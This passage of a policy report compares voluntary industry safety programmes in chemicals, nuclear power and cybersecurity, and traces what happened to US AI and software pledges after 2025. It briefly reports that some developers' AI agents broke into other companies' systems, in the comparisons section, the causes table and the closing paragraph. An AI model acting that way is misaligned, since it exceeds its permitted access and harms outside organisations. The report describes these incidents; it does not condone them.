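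Later studies are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare changes in members' emissions after 2005 with those at other plants, and found no discernible average effect of certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. But both studies are better evidence on certification than King's article, which relied on research published in the year the requirement took effect.

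One likely reason for the disappointing results is that the certifiers checked whether a company's management system met the programme's specification, not how much the company polluted. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limit.

The certification model has spread anyway. The American Chemistry Council (2026) announced that the Canadian industry association had agreed in February 2026 to make it the only way for members to meet their Responsible Care obligations. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The leaflet gives no figure for non-members, so readers cannot tell whether the programme contributed to the fall.

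### ISO 14001 and time in breach of the law

The evidence for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more favourable. Potoski and Prakash measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which a site was in breach of American air-pollution rules. They estimated that certification reduced this share by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

To deal with selection bias, they first estimated how likely each site was to seek a certificate, based on its size, emissions, inspections and record in 1995 and 1996, mostly before the standard existed. They then used that estimate to adjust the comparison between certified and uncertified sites. To separate the two steps, they assumed that a site's emissions affected its later compliance only by making it more or less likely to join, because the rules mostly govern equipment and procedures and seldom limit how much a site may emit.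 The results did not depend on this assumption, which could be wrong if regulators watch big polluters more closely.

Before the statistical correction, certified sites were in breach 11.4% of the time on average and uncertified sites 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the correction, which implies that the sites that sought certificates would otherwise have done worse than average. This is plausible, since sites with a mixed record were the most likely to join. But the estimate then depends on how well the model predicts which sites join. The study also had no data on other voluntary programmes that might explain some of the difference.

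A companion study, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), looked at pollution itself and found that certified sites reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, in a sample of over 3,000. The "weak sword" is the standard's limited power to monitor and punish its members. Other research on ISO 14001 has had mixed results, so these two studies are encouraging but not conclusive.

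### Inspections and keeping promises

Regulators' behaviour may explain part of the difference between programmes. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites that had committed to police themselves were more likely to improve their compliance if regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were also more likely to improve if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

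These findings are compatible. Regular inspection makes neglect easier to discover, and a careful company is less likely to lose business to a careless one when its competitors are watched too. A company that makes a commitment under threat may mainly want to end the threat.

Sites with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence. Potoski and Prakash, by contrast, found a slightly larger benefit from ISO 14001 when they included sites with past breaches (7.7 percentage points) than when they studied only sites with perfect records (6.5). Outside audits might help a badly run site more than a promise alone would, though neither study tested this.

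### PCI DSS: a standard enforced by contract

Shops that accept payment cards have to follow a private security standard, PCI DSS, which the major card networks introduced in 2004. Its requirements include encrypting card data, limiting access to it and testing systems for weaknesses. The networks write the standard into their contracts with banks, and the banks write it into their contracts with shops. If a shop breaks the standard, a network can fine the shop's bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. The shop can also lose the right to take cards, which would force many to close. The largest shops need an outside assessment every year, while smaller ones generally fill in a questionnaire.

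These sanctions are much stronger than Responsible Care's, yet many companies let their compliance lapse between assessments. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, reported that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined in 2019 were fully compliant, down from 55.4% in 2016, though its clients may not be typical.

Assessors have also passed companies from which attackers then stole card data. The payment processor Heartland passed its assessment in 2008, the year attackers stole data on roughly 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, weeks before thieves began taking data on 40 million cards. In 2009 Visa said that no company had been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but investigators who search a hacked company for faults will nearly always find one. If every breach is treated as proof of non-compliance, no breach can be used as evidence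 that the standard itself is inadequate.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many thefts PCI DSS has prevented. Contracts require almost every business that takes cards to follow it, so there is no comparable group of card-accepting businesses outside the standard to measure against.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, sets out five groups of controls against common internet attacks: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of user accounts and malware protection. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire that an outside body marks. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also checks the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year, and suppliers need one for some government contracts.

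The UK government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. This is evidence about actual losses, which most AI standards lack. But careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, so the figure does not show that the certificate caused the difference.

Selection alone could produce a gap nearly as large. Suppose that 0.2% of careful organisations and 2% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification has no effect on claims. If every certified organisation is careful, but only one in ten uncertified organisations is, the claim rate among uncertified organisations is 0.1 × 0.2% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.82%. Certified organisations would then make claims at a rate 89% lower.

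An organisation's size and insurance terms could matter too. A small charity probably attracts different attackers from a large manufacturer. Many smaller British organisations receive limited cyber insurance with their certificate. An attack that costs less than the policy's excess may never become a claim.

The controls very probably do some good, since installing updates closes holes that criminals are known to use. The government could measure how much by offering free certification to a random half of the organisations that apply for help and comparing losses in the two halves. An insurer could also publish claim rates before and after certification for organisations of the same size and sector.

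### Outside checks, sanctions and regulators

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO twice gave its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can inspect plants itself, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

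| Programme | Outside checks | Sanctions for members | Regulator in the background | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, early years | None required | Expulsion, unused | Environmental regulators | Pollution no better or worse than non-members'; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Compulsory certification | A system for disciplining members | Environmental regulators | No detectable effect of certification on emissions or accidents |
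| ISO 14001 | Yearly audits for certified sites | Weak | Air-pollution inspectors | Less time in breach; larger cuts in emissions |
| INPO | Inspections by the industry body | Referral to the regulator | A commission that can close plants | Favourable case study, without a comparison group |
| PCI DSS | Yearly assessment of the largest merchants | Fines; loss of card payments | Mainly the card networks | Compliance often lapses; effect on theft unknown |
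| Cyber Essentials | Marked questionnaire; technical tests for Plus | Loss of the certificate and some contracts | Data protection regulator | 92% fewer claims, cause unproven |

Outside checks alone do not explain the results, because ISO 14001 and the later version of Responsible Care both had them. What the auditor looks for and what happens after a bad report probably matter as much. ISO 14001 had weak sanctions, but government inspectors could also find the sites in Potoski and Prakash's study in breach of the law. INPO had a regulator ready to act on its findings.

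King and Lenox suggest that effective self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. An industry may need them partly because competition law often limits how far companies can punish a rival for breaking a shared code. Six cases are too few to prove that outside sanctions are needed, especially as the cases differ in many other ways.

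### Which comparisons with AI hold

The 2026 White House accord closely resembles early Responsible Care. Both set out how companies should organise themselves, but neither sets a limit on acceptable harm. As in the chemical industry, an accident at one AI developer can also damage the reputation of the others. A developer with poor controls could sign the accord to deflect scrutiny, as a polluter could join Responsible Care. The recent break-ins by some signatories' models don't prove that those companies signed for this reason, because a company that has just had an accident also has good reason to want better controls.

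Frontier AI is more like nuclear power in the number of companies, with few enough developers to meet in one room, know each other's staff and notice if one of them stays away. But nuclear utilities faced less competition because the government regulated their business, while AI developers compete for customers. A utility lost little by sharing a safety lesson, whereas an AI developer that shares one may reveal something about how its models work. The accord's signatories also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to which they could refer a member that ignored an auditor.

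The accord's small membership also makes it hard to study. King and Lenox could compare thousands of plants, but with only six signatories, one unusual company can change the average. The few frontier developers outside the accord differ from the signatories in size, country and the kind of models they release. Researchers will probably learn more from careful case studies, like Rees's work on INPO, than from statistics.

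AI also changes too fast for these methods. The first major evaluation of Responsible Care came out a decade after the programme began, and the studies of its certification rule more than a decade after that rule took effect. A chemical plant releases many of the same substances year after year, so a researcher can compare 1990 with 1996. An AI developer may replace its main model several times a year, and a fall in incidents could result from better safeguards, a less capable model or a change in how customers use it.

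The biggest difference is that AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions register. The law made chemical plants report their emissions whether or not they joined Responsible Care, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. New state laws on incident reports will help, but a developer that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that does not, and so may look worse. Researchers would need to know how much activity each developer monitored as well as how many incidents it found. The accord's signatories could supply both figures for the year before they signed, which would give later studies a baseline.

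## What happens when government encouragement is withdrawn

From January 2025, the US government revoked, paused or rewrote several of its efforts to make AI and software safer without new laws. By June 2026, it was negotiating voluntary agreements again. The months in between are only a partial test of whether companies keep following voluntary rules after the government stops encouraging them, because few people measured what companies did before and after, and much else changed at the same time.

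### Five things a government supplies

Governments encourage voluntary standards by convening meetings, providing technical staff, giving public recognition, using their purchasing power and threatening legal requirements. An administration can stop one of these and continue the rest, and how soon the effects appear depends on which one it stops.

When a government agency brings rival companies together, none of them has to move first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did this for software companies that signed its Secure by Design pledge. In The Record's November 2024 interview, *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*, an agency adviser described monthly meetings where about two companies presented their work to some 150 people, on the understanding that nobody would be quoted by name. If such meetings stop, companies keep their existing practices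 but learn less from each other, and nobody updates the pledge. An industry group can take over, but rivals then have to worry more about competition law.

Technical staff write guidance, test products and read what companies report. The loss of these staff is the hardest to reverse, because those who leave find other jobs and a later administration has to recruit and train replacements.

Governments use signing ceremonies, official lists of members and labels to publicly recognize companies that join. A company that has already had its ceremony keeps the publicity, so ending recognition mainly discourages companies that have not yet joined. Government labels depend more on continued support because nobody else can issue them.

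If government agencies buy only from suppliers that meet a standard, suppliers' incentive to comply starts with the rule and weakens as soon as the government repeals it. The incentive applies only to companies that want to sell to the government.

The p × d term in the decision rule for adopting a standard represents the threat of law. A president can reduce the federal part of this threat by opposing legislation, but cannot bind state legislatures, the EU or the next president.

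### The AI pledges and the renamed institute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their training runs and red-teaming results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The companies had made their White House pledges separately, most of them before Biden signed the order, so the revocation did not release them from those pledges.

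The pledges lost their government sponsor when the Biden administration, which had presented them as a bridge to legislation, left office. The officials who might have asked a company about a missing report left too. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion from safety to opportunity, and the United States did not sign the declaration. A year later in New Delhi, it joined more than 80 countries in signing a declaration that stresses the security of AI systems and "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk.

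The US AI Safety Institute's purpose changed more than its methods. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI that June. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST listed five aims for the centre: spreading AI through the economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of these aims is to reduce harm from AI models in general. But CAISI was still testing models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and it chaired a task force on these tests whose members include the NSA and the Department of Energy.

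Developers also kept cooperating. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Fourteen months after the revocation, NIST still listed agreements with frontier developers that give CAISI access to models before and after release. The agreements also waive the developers' terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the models' safeguards.

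The public may be learning less from this testing. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published results of pre-release tests on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In NIST's March briefing, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only developer whose models were the subject of a report. CAISI shares results confidentially with its American partners, which helps them fix flaws but gives customers no results to compare.

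NIST's consortium of outside organisations began in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with just over 200 members. By March 2026 it had more than 290, so the change of government does not appear to have driven members away, though the count does not measure how much work they do. NIST was then planning a "re-envisioned" consortium, and it renamed the consortium in May.

The AI RMF has also survived, but its future is uncertain. Eight months after the White House ordered its revision, NIST still listed the new version as planned work. The ordered deletions do not necessarily affect the framework's checks for safety and security, but the delay gives a company about to write an AI policy some reason to wait for the new text.

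NIST kept its role in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 names it in more than 25 of over 90 recommended actions. In March, the agency asked its advisory committee how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that finding staff for these tasks was a concern.

### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 to make software companies take more responsibility for security, instead of leaving it to their customers. CISA announced the pledge in May 2024 with 68 signatories. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* has seven goals:

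- get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password
- reduce the use of default passwords
- reduce whole classes of software flaw
- get more customers to install security updates
- publish a policy that lets outsiders look for flaws and report them without being sued
- describe flaws accurately and promptly in public records
- give customers the logs they need to detect intrusions

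A company promises a good-faith effort towards these goals and should publish any measurable progress within a year. It can choose which products to start with. The agency states that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence".

These terms were partly a compromise. Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that CISA had wanted firmer commitments but industry executives resisted. Companies complained that a young agency was trying to regulate software indirectly. In March 2025 the trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not mention the pledge.

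Three senior advisers ran the campaign. Jack Cable left in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek announced their resignations on 21 April, 17 days before the first signatories' one-year deadline. In the November interview, Cable had said CISA would find a civil-society organisation to judge companies' progress independently, publish its own reports and consider stricter requirements for the second year, all of which needed people to organise it. After the resignations, the acting director said the agency's approach would "evolve".

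Companies continued to sign, but more slowly.

| Date | Signatories | New signatories per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 68 | |
| November 2024 | 248 | About 30 |
| April 2025 | About 300 | About 10 |
| June 2026 | 367 | About 5 |

The April figure comes from Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025), and the last one from Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). Bright Defense sells security reviews, and CISA's undated list, *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, has only 267 names, so the growth after April 2025 is uncertain. Even if all the figures are right, most of the slowdown came before Lord and Zabierek resigned, so their departures can explain at most the later fall from ten new signers a month to five. The most eager companies probably signed first, and Trump's election may have discouraged others.

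Reporting was weak even while the programme had its full staff. In November 2024, Cable counted about 15 concrete progress reports among 248 signatories, although no company had yet reached its deadline. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, which is undated, lists ten companies. Cable had hoped that being absent from this list would embarrass companies. That works only if someone keeps the list up to date. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a company that did nothing from one whose report the agency never added.

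Some companies carried on without the agency's leaders. Bright Defense notes that the security company Sophos reported in July 2025 that it had made progress on all seven goals but not fully met every one. Sophos sells security to other businesses, so it benefits from such a report whether or not CISA reads it.

Lord and Zabierek also continued their work. They joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in mid-2025, according to MeriTalk's *Former CISA Officials to Continue Secure by Design Efforts at IST*. In November 2026 they launched their own organisation for software safety, according to *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Outside government they can still convene companies and offer expertise, but they cannot put a company on an official list or hint at regulation.

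More than 200 companies signed another letter, on cyber defence in the age of AI, in August 2026. It endorses measuring how much of a system the defences cover, how fast a company contains an attack, and whether its fixes work. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), a commentary by Rob Smith, argues that because the letter has no binding targets, business customers will have to enforce it through their questionnaires to suppliers. Companies were evidently still willing to sign commitments after one government pledge declined. But fewer officials were left to follow up, since CISA was "still recovering from major workforce cuts" in October 2026, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026).

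### The end of the software attestation

The federal government also used its purchasing power. From September 2022, its policy was that agencies should use software only from producers that attested to following secure development practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. The White House approved a common attestation form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The attestation was more than a pledge because a company representative had to sign the form, and a knowingly false statement to the government can be a crime.

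The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, ended the government-wide requirement on 23 January 2026. Its director criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security (quoted in Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). The OMB memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) makes each agency head responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. Agencies may still use the old form.

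Before the repeal in January 2026, the administration had already retracted a Biden-era plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, which many in industry took as a sign that it disliked the requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Some suppliers may therefore have relaxed their efforts before the repeal, so a study comparing the months just before and after it could miss part of the effect.

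Not all of industry welcomed the change. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, the executive director of SAFECode, an association that promotes secure software development, wrote that SAFECode had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework. Lipner added that an organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements anyway.

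If he is right, the repeal changes little at careful companies, although one that sells to ten agencies could face ten different questionnaires instead of one form. The requirement mattered most for suppliers that had to improve before they could sign, and they have now lost a reason to improve unless an agency asks. Their later conduct is also the hardest to observe, because the government no longer collects a form from everyone.

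### The Cyber Trust Mark

The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for internet-connected household products, such as cameras and baby monitors, that meet a cybersecurity standard. Shoppers will be able to scan a code on the label to find out how long the manufacturer promises to provide security updates. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) owns the label, set up the programme in March 2024 and relies on private companies to run it.

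In December 2024 the FCC conditionally approved 11 label administrators and chose one, the testing company UL Solutions, to lead the rest. The agency paused the programme in June 2025 because UL had a joint venture with a Chinese firm and testing sites in China. One administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew in August, according to the FCC (2026). UL resigned as leader on 19 December. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reported that the FCC began looking for a replacement in January.

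After UL left, a telecommunications lawyer told Cybersecurity Dive that the programme's future was doubtful unless the FCC's chairman made it a priority for 2026. The programme survived, and on 13 April the FCC appointed a non-profit, the ioXt Alliance, and described the programme as having "a greater emphasis on national security" (FCC, 2026). But *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (FCC, 2026) commits no public money. The administrators share the costs and ioXt accepts the risk of loss, so private organisations would pay if the government stalled the programme again.

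By November 2026 the FCC was still working on basic rules. It wants manufacturers to renew their certification every three years and is considering more frequent checks on baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The public can comment until 23 December. The agency also asked how to handle administrators that withdraw or lose their authority (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*), a problem it has already faced.

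Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner in charge of the Cyber Trust Mark rollout, hopes that labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026). That would be about three and a half years after the order that founded the label. A manufacturer that improved its cameras in 2024 to qualify still has no label to put on them. Nobody can replace this kind of encouragement, because a rival label would lack the government's name and shoppers would have to learn to trust it from scratch.

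### What ended with Performance Track

An older case from environmental policy shows that a government can withdraw encouragement for the opposite reason. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a programme called Performance Track from 2000 to 2009. Industrial sites could join if they had a good compliance record and an environmental management system, and promised improvements beyond what the law required. In return they got public recognition, a lower priority for routine inspections and some lighter rules. The programme had more than 500 member sites by the end.

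The programme's results were disputed. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general found that only two of 30 sampled members had met all their commitments. Coglianese and Nash, who studied the programme for years, found that members stood out more for their willingness to deal with government and local communities than for their environmental performance. The Obama administration closed the programme in 2009, after critics called it a public-relations exercise that was lenient with polluters. The members' association renamed itself the Stewardship Action Council and continued.

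The best-known research on Performance Track covers why sites joined and how they performed as members, but not what they did after 2009. A researcher could still compare former members with similar sites, because the law required many of both to keep reporting their toxic releases. Even a clear answer would apply only loosely to AI, because the EPA kept its inspectors and its power to fine when it withdrew recognition and privileges. A former member that let its standards slip would therefore have risked more inspections than before. In 2025, by contrast, the companies that had made AI pledges lost a friendly sponsor and also faced a smaller threat of federal regulation, so they had less reason to expect attention from Washington if their standards slipped.

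| Programme | What the government withdrew | What remained | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House AI pledges of 2023 | Recognition and a push for legislation | The companies' promises; testing by CAISI | Never formally ended; newer agreements get the attention |
| Secure by Design | The staff who led it | The pledge and the list of signatories | Open to new companies in June 2026; little sign of active follow-up |
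| Software attestation | The government-wide purchasing rule | Agencies' freedom to ask for the form | Rescinded |
| Cyber Trust Mark | Momentum, during a pause and a change of leader | The label and most administrators | Restarted; rules out for comment |
| Performance Track | Recognition, fewer inspections and lighter rules | Environmental law and inspectors | Closed since 2009 |

### Did AI companies behave differently?

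Some signs suggest that AI companies took their pledges less seriously after January 2025. Within weeks of the revocation, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed a passage about its White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. There is no sign that any safety practice changed along with the website. Still, a company that expected officials to check the page would probably have been more careful.

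Reduced safety reporting is better evidence of what happens when government encouragement is withdrawn. In 2025, Google released a leading model weeks before its safety report, and xAI released one without publishing any safety tests. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. But the index had also changed its questions and the companies it covered, so harder grading may explain part of the fall.

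Other evidence suggests that voluntary commitments can survive the loss of government encouragement. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published safety frameworks in February 2025, just after the revocation, to meet the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments had sponsored that commitment and France was hosting the next summit, so the commitment still had the support of other governments when the US government lost interest. Developers also kept their testing agreements with CAISI, which gives them expert testing at little cost.

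ISO/IEC 42001 certification grew after the revocation. Two of the four certification announcements that Bright Defense dated, Snowflake's and ServiceNow's, came after it, as did the first British accreditation of a certifier. The certificate never depended on the White House, and the same customers kept asking for it under the new president.

### Other causes at work

Several other things changed in the same period, some of which would have loosened companies' practices and some of which would have tightened them.

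| Cause | When | Likely effect on safety practices |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 model raised fears of Chinese competition | 20 January 2025 | Looser |
| EU duties for general-purpose models began | August 2025 | Tighter |
| California's law on safety frameworks took effect | January 2026 | Tighter |
| More business customers asked about AI certificates | Throughout | Tighter, for what customers can check |
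| Developers' agents broke into other companies' systems | Disclosed in mid-2026 | Tighter, especially for monitoring and sandboxes |

DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. If American developers became less careful in the spring of 2025, it is therefore hard to tell whether they were responding to the change in federal policy or to a cheap and capable rival.

OpenAI and Anthropic both cited competition from rivals when they loosened their promises, in April 2025 and February 2026. Both explanations may be true, but a company would be unlikely to announce that it was weakening a safety rule because nobody in government would object. Competition and the loss of government encouragement can also reinforce each other. A government that brings all the developers together can assure each one that its rivals have accepted the same restrictions. Without that assurance, each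 has more reason to fear losing business to the others.

### Two readings of the evidence

On a pessimistic reading, voluntary commitments weaken once the government stops backing them. Companies publish less, interpret the wording loosely and move staff to other work, but do not renounce the commitments because that would attract attention. On a more optimistic reading, customers and other governments sustain the commitments, and Washington's support never mattered much.

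| Evidence | Prediction if commitments decay | Prediction if customers and other laws support them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Interest falls after January 2025 | Growth continues | More certificates and certifiers |
| Secure by Design signatures | A sharp slowdown after the leaders left | Little change when they left | Slower growth, but most of the slowdown came earlier |
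| Safety reports on new models | More gaps until the sponsor returns | Fewer gaps once laws require reports | Late or missing reports in 2025; disputes over what counts as a new model in 2026 |
| Testing by CAISI | Developers gradually stop | Developers continue only if they gain from it | Agreements still in place in March 2026 |

The record on certification fits the optimistic reading well, because customers ask for the certificate and can see whether a supplier has one. The record on safety reports supports it less strongly. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers that argue about whether a model is new act as if the duty to report on new models exists. But with only a handful of cases, this pattern could easily have arisen by chance.

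The pessimistic reading is more plausible where no customer or other law asks for the practice. Few buyers ask whether a developer tells its rivals what it knows about risks, or how much research it does on AI's effects on society, and both were White House commitments. If these practices faded after January 2025, outsiders might never have noticed. The study that scored companies on those commitments used evidence from no later than December 2024, three weeks before the revocation. Scoring documents from 2026 on the same 30 questions would be the most direct test available. If scores had fallen only on the questions that EU or Californian law does not now cover, the loss of government encouragement would be a better explanation than a general decline in care.

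A weak result in 2026 would not by itself prove that commitments had weakened, because some may have been weak from the start. The Secure by Design pledge had produced few reports even while it still had enthusiastic staff and monthly meetings.

### Washington's return in 2026

Less than 17 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed one of his own asking developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review, and the accord with six companies followed in September. Companies have a practical reason to keep their commitments while the government is indifferent, because official encouragement may return at short notice and restarting a testing programme costs more than maintaining one.

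The government regained its ability to bring developers together almost at once. By early August, the leading developers had agreed to a testing framework, and the president could bring their executives to the White House for a signing. Expertise was harder to recover. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported in October that CISA was absent from the new AI security effort, although the agency had spent years building relations with software companies. CAISI, by contrast, had kept its testing agreements and its place in government through the change of administration. This contrast suggests that keeping a small technical team is a low-cost precaution for a government that may later change its mind.

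The government's return does not settle which reading is right. Officials came back because models had become much better at hacking, and the summer's break-ins added urgency. Nobody in the administration is known to have reviewed the 2023 pledges and found that they had failed. The accord does not mention such a review either, and it gives its signatories new duties and deadlines. If each administration replaces its predecessor's pledges, companies never have to report on the old ones and researchers never get a record long enough to compare, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account over time.

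The new agreements offer one comparison. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges but not the accord, so they face the same customers, state laws and European rules as the six signatories, without the accord's deadlines. If the signatories' published safety work improves in 2027 and Microsoft's and Amazon's does not, the sponsor's return is a likely cause. That result would still need supporting evidence from inside the companies, such as dated records of when and why each new control was proposed, because there are so few companies and the worst of the 2026 incidents involved signatories.
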